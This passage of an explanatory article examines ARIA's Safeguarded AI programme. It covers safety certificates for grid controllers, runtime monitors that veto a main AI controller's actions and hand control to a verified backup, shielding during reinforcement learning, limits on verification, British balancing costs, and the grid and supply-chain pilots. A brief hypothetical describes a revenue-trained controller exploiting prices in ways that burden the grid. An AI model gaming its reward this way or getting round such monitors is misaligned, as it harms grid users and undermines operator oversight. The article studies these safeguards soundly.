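The right-hand side is at most B(x) + 0.0001, so c can be 0.0001. If the grid starts at exactly 50 Hz, B(start) is zero and the bound over 100 steps is 100 × 0.0001, or 1%.

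For ordinary noise, this bound is true but far too pessimistic. In the long run, the deviation has a standard deviation of about 0.0115 Hz, so the limit is more than 43 standard deviations away. If the noise is normally distributed, the real probability has hundreds of zeros after the decimal point. The bound also grows with every step. At one step a minute, it reaches 100% within a week and no longer provides any guarantee.

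### How to tighten the bound

No choice of B could improve much on the certificate's 1% bound, even though that bound looks loose. The model gives only the average and standard deviation of the noise, and a very different kind of noise can have the same values. Suppose that w is zero almost all the time, but once in 10,000 steps on average it shifts the frequency by 0.5 Hz, up or down with equal chance, as the sudden loss of a large amount of generation or demand might. The probability of at least one such jump in 100 steps is 0.995%, and any bound that covers this case must be at least that high.

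The modeller has to assume more about the noise to get a better result. If it is normally distributed, a much steeper danger score works:

B(x) = e^(2000(x² − 0.25))

This also equals 1 at the limit, but near 50 Hz it is minute. The standard formula for a normal distribution gives

E[B(x′)] = 1.054 · e^(2000(0.9x² − 0.25))

The expected rise is greatest at x = 0, where it is about 4 × 10⁻²¹⁹. If the system starts at 50 Hz, the bound over 100 steps falls from 1% to about 5 × 10⁻²¹⁷. Over a year of one-minute steps, the bound is below 10⁻²¹².

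No engineer should believe that number for a real grid, because under a normal distribution this narrow, a power station would practically never trip. Both certificates are correct, and they differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude because of one assumption about rare events. A sensible model would combine small everyday noise with a separate list of outages, each with its own rate. The outages would then account for almost all of the bound, and engineers can check their rates against records.

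A limit on how far the system can move in one step also tightens the guarantee. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) uses a danger score that is at most 1 at the start and at least λ in every unsafe state, and that tends to shrink until the system reaches a target. This alone limits the probability of failure to 1/λ, however long the system takes. Because the system can move only so far in one step, its score needs at least N steps to climb from 1 to λ. If each step also multiplies the score by γ on average, the probability of failure is at most γᴺ/λ. In the paper's example, with λ at 100 and γ at 0.99, the bound drops from 1% to about 0.13% using the same danger score.

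### Checking each decision as it comes

The third condition must hold in every safe state, and a large system has too many of them to check individually. With 300 batteries and only ten charge levels for each, there are 10³⁰⁰ combinations, even without counting weather or faults. Checking all of them in advance could take computation that grows exponentially with the number of batteries. Dalrymple's thesis instead proposes running a fast verifier inside the control system. The operator knows how full each battery is when a decision is due, so the verifier only has to consider one state, one proposed action and the events that might follow.

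In this design, the main controller is a powerful AI that proposes an action, and a runtime monitor checks the proposal. If the monitor rejects it, a backup controller takes over. The backup is simpler and earns less money, but it has a stronger guarantee over a wider range of situations.

Suppose the backup controller can handle the loss of the largest power station as long as the batteries hold at least 300 megawatt-hours. They now hold 310, and the main controller proposes to sell 5 every minute. The monitor accepts the first sale, which leaves 305, and the second, which leaves 300. It rejects the third, and the backup controller keeps the remaining energy in the batteries.

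Each action that the monitor accepts leaves the system in a state that the backup controller is certified to handle. Engineers therefore don't have to prove anything about the main controller, which could be a neural network of any size. They do have to verify the backup controller in advance for every state in which it might take over, but this proof is much smaller because the backup can follow a simple rule, such as discharging in proportion to the fall in frequency.

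The monitor's standard has to be very strict, because small risks add up over many decisions. If the limit is one in 10,000 a year and the controller decides once a minute, each decision can carry a risk of only about one in 5 billion. The monitor couldn't establish that by simulating possible futures, because under the 3/t rule it would have to run some 16 billion simulations every minute without a failure. So even for a single action it needs a certificate or some other proven bound, which engineers would have to prepare beforehand.

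Dalrymple and colleagues also have the monitor look for signs that the world model is wrong. In the frequency example, the second certificate assumes that the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.005 Hz. If the noise suddenly shifts the frequency by 0.05 Hz, ten times as much, that assumption is almost certainly wrong. The operator can't respond by switching the controller off, because the grid still needs to be controlled. The backup controller has to bring the system to a safe state, and its own guarantee should rest on weaker assumptions than the failed one. In the framework's driverless car example, the backup has its own world model for this reason, along with a shorter list of safety rules.

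Operators can also let a guarantee expire, for example by verifying the controller for one day at a time and switching to a safe mode whenever the next day's verification fails. The verifier then has to cover 1,440 one-minute steps instead of a whole year's, and it can use the latest information about which lines and power stations are out of service. The annual limit of one in 10,000 still applies, which leaves about one in 3.65 million for each day.

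### Training the controller to pass

A monitor that often rejects the main controller's actions keeps the system safe but wastes most of the AI's value. Developers typically train the main controller by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions in a simulator and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring a high reward. If the reward is revenue, the controller may learn to empty the batteries every evening, when prices peak. In service, the monitor would then stop it every evening, and the backup controller would run the grid during the most profitable hours.

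Shielding addresses this by using the verifier during training. The simulator removes any action that the verifier would reject, so the controller learns only from permitted ones. Dalrymple's thesis recommends this because it makes training more efficient. It should also improve the controller's decisions. If the controller can never go below 300 megawatt-hours, it can earn more by buying extra energy at noon, which leaves more to sell above that level. The shield has to stay in place after training, however, because the controller was never trained on the consequences of forbidden actions and so could not learn to avoid them.

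The thesis also describes training on counterexamples. When the verifier finds a state in which the controller breaks the specification, the developer adds that state to the training data. The process repeats until the verifier finds no more failures. Because this method aims to verify the network itself in advance, size is again a problem.

### How large a system can researchers verify?

In the thesis, Ammann accepts that finding a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible, and proposes training a second neural network to serve as the certificate. A computer then has to check that this second network satisfies conditions like the three above. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such method and tested it on three simulated control tasks. Its certificate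 puts an upper limit on the probability that the system enters an unsafe state or fails to reach its target.

The 2023 experiment by Žikelić and colleagues shows that a proven guarantee can be far below observed performance. A simulated agent had to cross a square of nine rooms without touching the walls, while random noise disturbed each step. The state consisted only of the agent's position, given by two numbers. The earlier method could not prove anything about the complete journey, so the researchers split it into shorter legs and gave the computer up to four hours for each. It found a route with three legs, for which the proven chances of success were 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Their product guarantees only a 33.0% chance of success for the whole journey. In the simulated journeys that the researchers plotted, the agent never hit a wall.

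*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that divides the state space into small cells and calculates the worst possible violation of the certificate's conditions in each one. Training then reduces the sum of these violations. When the sum reaches zero, the conditions hold in every cell and the proof is complete. The program splits cells where violations remain and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

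It can also train the controller and the certificate together, which steers the controller towards behaviour that can be certified. One test simulated the XV-15, a NASA aircraft whose rotors tilt forward after take-off. The trained controller had to take it from near-hover to forward flight. Most of the other tests used geometric Brownian motion, a standard random process whose noise grows with the size of its variables, because it is easy to add variables to it. All the proofs in the table concern the probability of reaching a target before entering an unsafe state.

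| System | Variables | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | Proof of at least 95% | 11 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | Proof of at least 95% | 1.2 hours |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | Proof of at least 95% | 32 hours |
| XV-15, with the controller trained at the same time | 3 | Proof of at least 95% | 23 hours |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 10 | Sampled estimate of at least 99.9994%, on a condition | 94 seconds |

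The previous best method ran out of memory at three variables. The newer method reached five, but its computing time rises steeply. Adding the fifth variable multiplied the time by 27, and if each further variable did the same, ten variables would take about 50,000 years on the single desktop processor used. At that rate of growth, a thousand times more computing power would allow only about two more variables in the same time.

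The last row is a weaker kind of result than the others, although it looks better on every count. For that row, Kong and colleagues checked the conditions at a million random points instead of dividing up the state space. This let them conclude, with a one-in-a-billion chance of error, that the conditions hold everywhere except in a region with at most 0.013% of the probability under the distribution they sampled from. Nobody knows where this region is or what happens inside it. Kong and colleagues make clear that the 99.9994% figure applies only if the conditions hold there too.

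A region of 0.013% can be wide when there are many dimensions. If the points are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube, a smaller cube with 0.013% of its volume spans 41% of the range of every variable. With 300 variables, it would span over 97%. The system might also spend far more than 0.013% of its time in that region, since a controller does not visit states at random. Sampling is still useful because it exposes bad certificates with little computation. In each of these tests, the certificate from ordinary training failed at one or more of the sampled points until Kong and colleagues adjusted it.

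Work on power systems shows the same division between proofs and samples. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) trains a neural network as a mathematical test of whether a grid is stable. The researchers verify it rigorously on small grids but check only samples on medium-sized ones, because larger grids require more computation. They argue that because the same network components serve grids of every size, success on enough small and medium grids makes a rigorous guarantee for the medium ones "almost assured". The argument is reasonable engineering, but it isn't a proof, and a single counterexample between the samples would invalidate the guarantee.

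Other researchers prove narrower guarantees. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) covers neural networks that choose power station settings to meet demand cheaply within the grid's physical limits. The method calculates the largest violation of those limits that the neural network could cause for any input in a given range. Exact calculation scales poorly, so the method uses faster bounds that developers can also apply during training. The result covers each set of settings separately, and does not cover how the grid's frequency would change over the following minutes.

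The layout of a grid also complicates verification. Some neural networks treat the grid as a graph, with power stations and customers as nodes and transmission lines as edges. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) describes formal verification of such networks as still limited in scope. Most earlier methods allow for uncertainty at the nodes or in the layout, but on a real grid the electrical properties of the lines are also uncertain. The paper extends verification to a type of network that takes account of both the nodes and the lines.

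The battery controller has to handle 300 charge levels, whereas the largest proof in the table has five variables. Its limit is also much stricter, at one failure in 10,000 years, while the proofs allow one in 20 attempts. Developers could reduce the number of variables by treating the whole fleet as one big battery, which might leave only total charge, frequency, demand and wind output. They would then have to prove that this simple model covers everything the real fleet can do. Total charge is a poor guide to available power if half the batteries are empty and the other half full, so the model would have to assume an unfavourable split. As a result, the operator would hold back more energy than it usually needs.

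They could also divide the grid into regions and verify each one separately, under stated assumptions about what flows across its borders. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of decomposition. But the risks of the parts add up, as they did in the nine rooms. If the probability of failure is bounded at 1% for each of ten regions, the bound for the whole grid is about 10%.

These methods seem much closer to proving that a simple backup controller is safe in a simplified model than to verifying the AI itself. With a verified backup, the AI contributes only when the monitor lets it act, so the value of the arrangement depends on how often that happens.

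## What could autonomous AI be worth on an electricity grid?

An AI that acts only when a monitor permits is worth having if those actions save a lot of money. ARIA put the cost of balancing Britain's grid in 2022/3 at £7 billion, while Dalrymple gave a figure of "over £3 billion annually" in 2025. The system operator's own data support the lower figure.

### How much balancing costs

The balancing bill covers reserve, fast response, relief for overloaded lines, voltage control, system stability and the ability to restart after a blackout, according to NESO's *Balancing costs*. The table gives the totals for financial years, which run from April to March.

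| Period | Balancing costs |
|---|---|
| 2022/23 | About £4.1 billion |
| 2023/24 | £2.4 billion |
| Calendar year 2024 | £2.5 billion |
| Calendar year 2025 | £2.99 billion |
| 2025/26 | £3.09 billion |

The latest total is from NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026), and NESO also published the two calendar-year totals. The 2023/24 figure is from *Curtailment costs to rise above £3bn before plunging*, a Utility Week article on the operator's first assessment of these costs. The article puts that year's bill about £1.7 billion below the previous year's, which implies about £4.1 billion for 2022/23.

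ARIA's £7 billion is hard to reconcile with these totals. The Nuclear Industry Association used NESO's data to calculate a total of £11.8 billion for the 44 months from September 2021 to April 2025. If 2022/23 had accounted for £7 billion of that, the other 32 months would have cost an average of only £1.8 billion a year, less than any year in the table. The association was arguing that balancing is expensive, so it had no reason to understate the total. ARIA may have included other costs, but by NESO's usual measure the 2022/23 bill was about £4 billion.

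The bill depends heavily on factors no controller can change. The operator attributed most of the fall in 2023/24 to cheaper wholesale energy. NESO also publishes a benchmark that predicts each month's cost from only the wholesale electricity price and the amount of wind generation, based on how these related to costs over the previous three years. For 2025/26, the benchmark came to £2.94 billion, about 5% below the actual total, although the error was much larger in individual months. Better control could still reduce the bill, because the benchmark assumes that NESO runs the grid much as before. But if costs fell after an operator installed an AI controller, that would be weak evidence for the controller unless the analysis adjusted for wind and prices.

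### Where the money goes

Most of this money pays for moving generation from one place to another. When Scottish wind farms produce more than the lines to the south can carry, NESO pays some of them to switch off and pays gas plants closer to the customers to run instead. These constraint costs came to £1.9 billion in 2025-26, about 61% of the total, according to *Delays to electricity grid upgrades risk higher consumer bills*, a press release from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor.

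Prices from March 2026, the most expensive month of that year, show why this adds up quickly. On average, NESO paid about £8 for each megawatt-hour it asked generators not to produce and £145 for each extra one it bought, so moving one megawatt-hour cost around £153. NESO had to switch off 1.47 million megawatt-hours of wind that month, which at £153 each comes to £225 million. The actual cost of overloaded lines was £287.5 million, out of a total balancing bill of £373 million.

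For the smaller categories, NESO has published a forecast covering June to November 2026.

| Category | Six-month forecast | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | £1,268 million | 73% |
| Frequency control | £186 million | 11% |
| Reserve | £72 million | 4% |
| Energy imbalance | £58 million | 3% |
| Restoration and other | £147 million | 8% |

The constraint share is higher than the 61% for 2025-26, probably in part because NESO also counts payments for voltage control as constraints. The rest of the forecast looks about right so far. It implied non-constraint costs of £73.0 million for June, and NESO's *June 2026 monthly balancing cost report* (2026) puts the actual figure at £76.8 million. At the forecast rates, frequency control would cost about £370 million a year and reserve about £140 million.

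The battery controller's most obvious job is to hold the right amount of energy for sudden faults. Even if it made frequency control and reserve free, it would save about a sixth of the 2025/26 bill.

### What better control could save, and what needs new wires

An AI controller could help most directly with frequency control and reserve. With data on how full every battery is and an estimate of how likely a fault is in the next hour, it could hold back less energy on a calm night and more before a storm. But the price of these services is already falling without AI. NESO paid less for its fast frequency services in March 2026 than a year earlier, mainly because more batteries were competing to supply them. That leaves less spending for an AI to reduce by optimising the same batteries.

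Part of the reserve bill comes from forecasting errors. NESO's day-ahead forecast of demand missed by an average of 682 megawatts in 2025/26, up from an average of 628 over the previous five years, and errors in forecasting sunshine contributed the most. AI could save money here as decision support, because a better forecast lets the control room buy less reserve. Nobody has to hand over control or prove anything about the forecaster, provided that staff still hold enough reserve to cover a bad forecast.

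The control room also sometimes passes over a cheaper unit and uses a more expensive one. NESO calls how often this happens the skip rate. In March 2026 it was 30%, excluding choices made for the sake of the network. The skip rate alone doesn't show how much a faster optimiser could save, because it doesn't measure how much more the expensive units cost, and some skips have good reasons. For example, a battery may offer the lowest price but have too little charge to deliver for long enough.

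Constraints are much harder to reduce by control alone. Balancing cost £24.8 million on 12 March 2026, when wind was strong and many Scottish lines were out of service. A week later, the same control room was running the grid, but there was little wind, NESO did not have to switch any wind generation off, and balancing cost £2.5 million.

Batteries can store some of the surplus, but only until they are full. NESO switched off 110 gigawatt-hours of wind on 17 March. A fleet of 300 batteries in the right places, each with a capacity of 100 megawatt-hours, could have stored 30 gigawatt-hours of that, or 27%. If the wind had continued and the lines had stayed full, the batteries would have had no room for more the next day, even with a perfect controller. The fleet would be most useful when windy and calm hours alternate, because it could discharge through the lines during the calm hours.

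There are also ways to get more out of existing lines:

- Dynamic line rating adjusts a line's limit to the weather, since wind and cold air let it carry more current without overheating. Energy Market Price (2026), a news digest, reports a NESO projection of up to £400 million of savings for consumers in 2030.
- An intertrip disconnects a generator automatically when a line fails, so that NESO can load the remaining lines more heavily beforehand. NESO credits a group of contracts for intertrips, voltage control and stability with £118.6 million of savings between April 2025 and February 2026.
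- Outage planning chooses when to take lines out of service for maintenance. NESO estimates that this saved £329 million in March 2026 alone, though the figure depends heavily on what one assumes would have happened otherwise.

AI might improve each of these, but NESO already does the last two and is upgrading its control room for the first, so the gain from AI is only what it adds to that work. Outage planning also leaves plenty of time for a person to check the AI's result.

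NESO has identified network construction as the "most impactful" way to cut balancing costs in the long run, pv magazine reports, although building requires outages that raise costs in the meantime. The energy regulator, Ofgem, estimates that the transmission grid needs £70 billion of investment between 2025 and 2031. According to the National Audit Office, 64 of the 80 projects that NESO identified as necessary are under way, but most are at an early stage and will probably miss the best dates for limiting constraint costs.

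### When a cleverer battery makes things worse

A controller that earns more for a battery's owner does not necessarily save the grid money. Suppose the wholesale price is £100 per megawatt-hour on a windy evening and the lines out of Scotland are full. A Scottish battery sells one megawatt-hour and earns £100. NESO then has to cut Scottish wind output by one megawatt-hour and buy the same amount from a gas plant in England. At March's prices, this costs about £153. The grid as a whole is worse off, even though the sale was a sensible decision for the owner.

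Energy Market Price reports that the British government is looking for better ways to reward batteries that help when power lines are full, because some current practices make grid constraints worse. An AI controller following the same prices would exploit them more thoroughly than a person does. A safety guarantee wouldn't prevent this, since the grid's frequency can stay safe throughout. The owner's extra revenue is therefore a poor measure of the controller's economic value, which can be negative even when the owner earns more.

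### How a yearly saving becomes a headline

Large claims about infrastructure often come from adding up many years of savings. A saving of S a year for n years, with a discount rate r for money that arrives later, is worth today

PV = S × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) / r

Suppose an AI controller cuts constraint costs by 10%, or £190 million a year, and the combined cost of frequency control and reserve by 20%, or about £100 million a year. These percentages are invented. Together, the cuts would save about £300 million a year. Over 25 years at a 3.5% discount rate, the fraction in the formula is about 16.5, so the saving is worth £4.9 billion. Other assumptions would give a very different value for the same annual saving.

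| Assumption | Value today |
|---|---|
| £300 million a year for 25 years at 3.5% | £4.9 billion |
| The same, but starting five years later | £4.2 billion |
| The same, at a discount rate of 7% | £3.5 billion |
| Only 10 years of savings, at 3.5% | £2.5 billion |
| 25 years at 3.5%, with the saving shrinking by 10% each year | £2.2 billion |

The case where the value shrinks deserves the most attention, because new lines would remove many of the constraints that the controller was saving money on. In the system operator's assessment, as reported by Utility Week, curtailment costs pass £3 billion a year by the end of the decade, then fall once the big network projects are finished. The National Audit Office gives a much higher figure for constraint costs, up to £7.8 billion by 2030 without concerted action. An AI ready in 2028 could be very valuable for a few years, but if certification took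 until the mid-2030s, most of the possible savings might already be gone.

Past forecasts of these costs were too high. EDF Energy points out that NESO's scenarios for reaching net zero emissions put 2025 constraint costs at between £2.6 billion and £4.2 billion, while the actual figure was £1.8 billion. An estimate of AI's value that starts from the 2030 forecasts could be wrong by a factor of two because of forecast error alone.

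ARIA looked for applications worth billions of pounds at full deployment, a threshold that is fairly easy to meet under the formula. A present value of £1 billion requires savings of only £61 million a year for 25 years, or 2% of the 2025/26 balancing bill. It seems quite plausible that better control of some kind could save that much. NESO says its own strategy saved at least £1.3 billion over its second business plan period, partly through changes in how it prices frequency risk and buys reserve. That makes large savings more credible, but an AI controller has to find savings beyond those NESO is already making.

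A cut in balancing costs may also not lower bills by the same amount. NESO notes that reducing these costs can require investment elsewhere in the system, and that some balancing costs replace charges customers would otherwise have paid in another form. If an operator spent £200 million a year on batteries and software to save £300 million a year on balancing, the country would gain £100 million a year.

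### Could AI have prevented the blackouts?

Avoiding blackouts could add to this value. Dalrymple opened his 2025 essay with the Iberian blackout of that April and a substation fire that had closed Heathrow Airport for a day some weeks earlier. The fire led to more than 1,300 cancelled flights and tens of millions in losses. He called both precisely the kind of incident that AI could help mitigate.

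For Iberia, he suggested that AI could make better decisions about charging and discharging storage and stop renewable plants from destabilising the grid's frequency. He wrote this less than six weeks after the blackout, while the Spanish authorities were still investigating. He relied on the early view of the grid's experts that fluctuating renewable output and synchronisation problems were to blame, which is not enough to show that an AI controller would have prevented the blackout.

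Whether it could have helped depends on what failed. If supply suddenly fell short of demand, a fleet of well-charged batteries could have filled the gap from almost anywhere on the grid. But voltage varies from place to place, and NESO says voltage control depends so much on location that only a limited set of plants can help. If the problem was voltage, the batteries would have had to be near the right substations, with voltage-control equipment and permission to use it. The grid could still have collapsed even if an AI that managed only their charge had made every decision correctly.

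Dalrymple proposed an AI that would monitor transformers for ageing oil, worn insulation and overheating, all of which experts thought might have contributed to the Heathrow fire. This could be useful, but it would be decision support, because an engineer would have to respond to the AI's alarm by inspecting the transformer and repairing or replacing it.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 transformers, one of which will fail this year. The AI has a 90% chance of flagging that one, but it also flags 2% of the healthy ones. The operator gets about 21 alarms, of which at most one is real. Inspecting 21 transformers costs little compared with closing Heathrow, so the AI could easily be worth its price. Its value would come from good detection and from somebody acting on the alarms, and a proof about autonomous control would not add to it.

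As a rough estimate, if a national blackout costs £5 billion and happens once in 50 years, the expected loss is £100 million a year. A controller that halved the risk would be worth £50 million a year, which is useful but much less than the £300 million annual saving in the earlier example. A controller that caused one extra blackout every 17 years would cancel that saving. One extra blackout every 1,000 years would cost £5 million a year on average, and one every 10,000 years would cost only £0.5 million. On these numbers, the economic case requires strong evidence that the controller would not often cause blackouts, but it doesn't require anything close to the strictest safety targets. Those targets would have to be justified by the deaths, the disruption and the public's reluctance to let a machine cause a blackout.

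### The grid pilots

ARIA funded two research pilots on electricity grids, SAINTES at the University of Exeter and SAGEflex (Safeguarded AI Agents for Grid-Edge Flexibility) at Oxford. SAGEflex ran from February 2025 to May 2026 and dealt with electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. Millions of these devices will join Britain's grid over the next decade, and the Oxford researchers consider central control of them infeasible because there would be too much to compute and communicate.

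Their alternative is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each device has its own AI controller and all the controllers learn together in a simulator. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* sets out three objectives: a series of increasingly difficult test problems, a software platform for training and comparing controllers, and an extension of that platform to work with ARIA's gatekeeper. The extension was also meant to help the gatekeeper's designers understand what grid applications need.

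The project's case for economic value includes an International Energy Agency estimate that flexible devices could reduce the cost of reinforcing electricity networks worldwide by a cumulative $270 billion by 2040. The estimate covers smart flexibility in general and does not give separate shares for AI or safety guarantees.

*ARIA SAGEflex*, the project page of the research group PSAL Oxford, lists two key outputs. One is a demonstration that data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by quickly limiting the power their chips use. The other is GradMAP, a training method that is the closest published result to the battery controller.

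In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) simulated 1,000 homes on the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard test model of a local distribution network. Each home had solar panels and one controllable device: 334 had batteries, 333 had heat pumps and 333 had small generators. Each device had its own small neural network, which chose an action every 15 minutes using eight local inputs, including the time, the electricity price, the outdoor temperature and the voltage at the house. The neural networks did not communicate with each other after training.

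During training, the program simulated the whole network and calculated how each device's action affected the voltages. Most reinforcement learning finds such effects by trial and error in the simulator, which takes much longer. GradMAP also saves time by reusing each long calculation for many small improvements to the controllers, as long as their behaviour hasn't changed too much since. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation graphics processor, three to five times faster than the best competing method.

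To keep voltages within limits, the method adds a penalty to the operating cost. In simplified form, the controllers try to minimise

cost + λ × V

where V measures how far the voltages stray outside the permitted range. After each round of training, the program raises λ in proportion to the violations that remain, so they become more and more expensive. Similar penalties cover limits on the devices, such as how much energy a battery must hold at the end of the day.

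Adding a voltage penalty to training reduced the highest voltage on one test day from 8.6% to 5.95% above nominal, still over the 5% limit. It also raised that day's operating cost by about 6%, from $4,452 to $4,724. Over 31 test days, GradMAP's total cost was about 12% lower than a simple baseline's.

That 12% is measured against a baseline in which the batteries did nothing, the heat pumps held one temperature and the generators ran at full power all day, so it doesn't estimate what AI would save on a real grid. A timer that charged the batteries at night would presumably also have beaten this baseline. The comparison with other learning methods is more informative. GradMAP had the lowest cost and among the fewest violations.

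GradMAP also provides no quantitative safety guarantee. Its penalty discourages violations during training but does not limit their probability afterwards, and some still occurred on the test day. Even if all 31 days of January had been free of violations, the 3/t rule would support only the claim that fewer than about one day in ten has a violation, assuming the days are independent and January is typical of the year.

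Adding a gatekeeper to such a system would be difficult, because the voltage depends on what all the homes do together. Suppose the network can safely accept 2 megawatts of exports and each of the 1,000 homes can export 5 kilowatts. A monitor with data from only one home has to limit it to 2 kilowatts in case all the others export as well. On most evenings few of them do, so the limit wastes capacity. A central monitor could share the 2 megawatts more efficiently, but it would need the communication that the design was supposed to avoid.

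### Does AI advise or act in the control room?

The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* states that the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators and the firms that pool small devices from adopting multi-agent reinforcement learning. Thomas Morstyn, who led the project, called it the fundamental gap for industry adoption. This supports the idea that a guarantee could add value, but the evidence comes from the people who proposed to supply one. Operators might also hold back for other reasons, such as doubts that the AI would save enough money.

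Britain's operator, NESO, can now use many more batteries without such a learning system. In December 2023, it introduced the Open Balancing Platform, software that lets the control room send instructions to many small units at once. By March 2026, the volume of battery actions in the Balancing Mechanism was more than 15 times its April 2023 level. NESO credits the platform with much of this growth, so an autonomous controller would have to produce savings beyond what the platform already achieves.

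## Which other sectors are candidates, and what did the pilots find?

Electricity was ARIA's standard example, but the £5.4 million first phase also funded pilots in seven other fields: medicine supply, drug manufacturing, clinical trials, mobile networks, driverless cars, bridges and business processes. With the two grid projects, these make up the nine teams reported in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*.

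### What ARIA was looking for

ARIA's 2024 call for proposals listed seven conditions for a field to suit an early demonstration. Each condition affects whether anyone could prove something useful in that field.

1. The problem comes in sizes, from simple to complex. Proof methods can handle only a few variables at present, so researchers need a small version to start from, such as one warehouse.
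2. The science is known. The difficulty should come from having many moving parts, because a guarantee built on disputed science is only as good as one side of the dispute.
3. The system is predictable in principle, so that tiny measurement errors do not swamp the forecast.
4. The field needs high trust, and unreliability is already keeping AI out. Otherwise operators can have the benefits without paying for a proof.
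5. The data are free of systemic bias, or the team has a plan for dealing with it.
6. The value is large enough to repay the cost of building a world model.
7. Operators already have some way of doing the job, however rough or costly, so that researchers can measure whether the new controller is better.

The third condition rules out long forecasts of chaotic systems. If an error doubles every hour, it grows about a millionfold in 20 hours. The model must then allow for such a wide range of outcomes that it can't give a useful bound. A controller that takes new measurements every ten minutes has a much easier task, since the error grows by only 12% between measurements.

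Bias can also be a problem in control systems. Suppose clinics in a poor district have ordered little of a drug because they could not afford it. A world model fitted to past orders would underestimate the district's need for it. A certificate could then be correct about the model, in which shortages are rare, while patients in that district go without the drug.

ARIA asked for a total of billions of pounds in value in its 2024 call, and for hundreds of millions of pounds a year in mature use in Ammann's 2026 thesis. These figures roughly agree if the first is a sum over many years, since £200 million a year for 25 years is worth about £3.3 billion today at a 3.5% discount rate. If ARIA originally meant billions every year, it has lowered its threshold about tenfold.

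The list doesn't include a safe fallback as a condition, even though the design with a monitor and a backup controller depends on one. It also omits how quickly the AI must decide. When decisions can take hours, a person can review each one, and the operator may get most of the benefit from an AI that only gives advice. Slow systems are therefore often where operators least need a guarantee, although they are also often the easiest to guarantee.

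### Medicine supply and manufacturing

The supply-chain pilot, SAILS, has the most detailed public account of the seven pilots. The software start-up HASH leads it with computer scientists at Oxford, according to HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025). During 2025 the team held more than 100 interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 biopharmaceutical companies. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes six decisions that a safeguarded AI might recommend or make.

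| Decision | Harm to be bounded | Value that HASH cites |
|---|---|---|
| Reroute or pause a shipment that is about to get too warm or cold | Patients receive spoiled medicine | Over $35 billion a year lost worldwide |
| Choose settings when production moves from laboratory to factory | Temperature, pressure or mixing speed leaves its safe range | 10% more yield and 30% fewer rejected batches |
| Audit a supplier or move orders to another | Critical supplies stop during the switch | 19% of organisations put their exposure to one major incident at $500 million or more |
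| Set production rates and lead times | The plan breaks limits on staff or equipment, or delays a more important product | 10–20% more output from existing equipment |
| Open, close or merge plants over 5–10 years | Too little capacity for a critical medicine | Up to 20% lower operating costs |
| Speed up deliveries or reallocate stock in a shortage | One region or group of patients suffers disproportionately | No figure |

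Most of these figures come from consultancies, and none measures the effect of HASH's system or of a guarantee. The $35 billion is the total loss from temperature problems, much as the balancing bill is the total cost of balancing a grid. A mainstream AI might prevent a good part of that loss by predicting which shipments are at risk and alerting the haulier.

Some of HASH's safety rules would also need rewriting before anyone could prove them. One requires the temperature system to "always correctly detect" a problem, but sensors fail, so no valid proof could show that the chance of a miss is zero. Another forbids any recommendation that raises the risk of a temperature problem. Suppose a slow route has a 1% risk but delivers the drug too late for the patient, while a faster one has a 2% risk and arrives in time. The rule forbids the faster route, which is probably the better choice.

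A rule about stock would be easier to prove. Suppose a hospital uses an average of 100 doses of a drug a week, with a standard deviation of 20, and new stock takes four weeks to arrive. If demand is normally distributed and independent from week to week, the hospital will use an average of 400 doses during the wait, with a standard deviation of 40. To keep the chance of running out before a delivery to 1 in 1,000, it needs about 524 doses in stock when it orders. To meet a limit ten times stricter, 1 in 10,000, it needs about 549, only 25 more.

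But if a pandemic could double demand, the hospital needs at least 800 doses, and some will probably expire unused. The assumption about rare events matters much more than the choice of limit, as it did for the noise in the grid's frequency.

The world model also has to cover more than one hospital. The research lab Ink & Switch gives the example of a surge in vaccine demand while a factory is short of staff and refrigerated transport is scarce. A planner who reroutes a shipment for good local reasons could leave another region short or displace another critical medicine several steps down the supply chain.

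Many of the people HASH interviewed wanted to check, approve and change the AI's decisions before those decisions took effect, and did not want full automation in the near term. But staff often could not see how existing AI tools had reached a recommendation. They then repeated the analysis by hand, even when the tool had a low error rate, so the AI added work instead of saving it.

A certificate might help here even without autonomous control, because checking it by computer could replace the repeated analysis. The planner would still have to trust the world model. Planners already correct their tools by hand for known errors and omissions, such as a forecast that is always too high in one market or a tariff that nobody has entered yet.

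The most consistent obstacle was a lack of usable data. Some factory machines store their records only locally, suppliers may be unable or unwilling to share theirs, and the reasons for past decisions are often not written down. HASH proposes six steps, in which a company joins up its data, writes down how decisions work, and then adds monitoring, prediction, decision support and finally automated action. Each step is useful in itself, so a company could get much of the value before it needs a guarantee.

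HASH planned pilots with multinational companies for 2026. Its report on the first year describes models and safety rules but includes no calculated guarantee or measured gain.

The other pharmaceutical pilot, on manufacturing, brings together the University of Birmingham and the drug company AstraZeneca. The University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* lists it as active from January 2025 to November 2027, well past the March 2026 end date in ARIA's call. It may have received one of the few extensions ARIA said it was considering. The project record names no decision, harm, value or result.

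ARIA's example in this field is tuning bioreactors, vessels in which living cells produce drugs such as antibodies. An AI might adjust the temperature or the supply of nutrients, and the danger is that a contaminated or ineffective batch could reach patients. Because manufacturers test batches before release, in most failures the company would lose a batch but nobody would be hurt, unless the drug was already scarce. The modelling looks harder, because HASH describes yields from living cells as inherently variable and production times as less predictable than for drugs made by chemical synthesis.

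### Clinical trials, bridges and business processes

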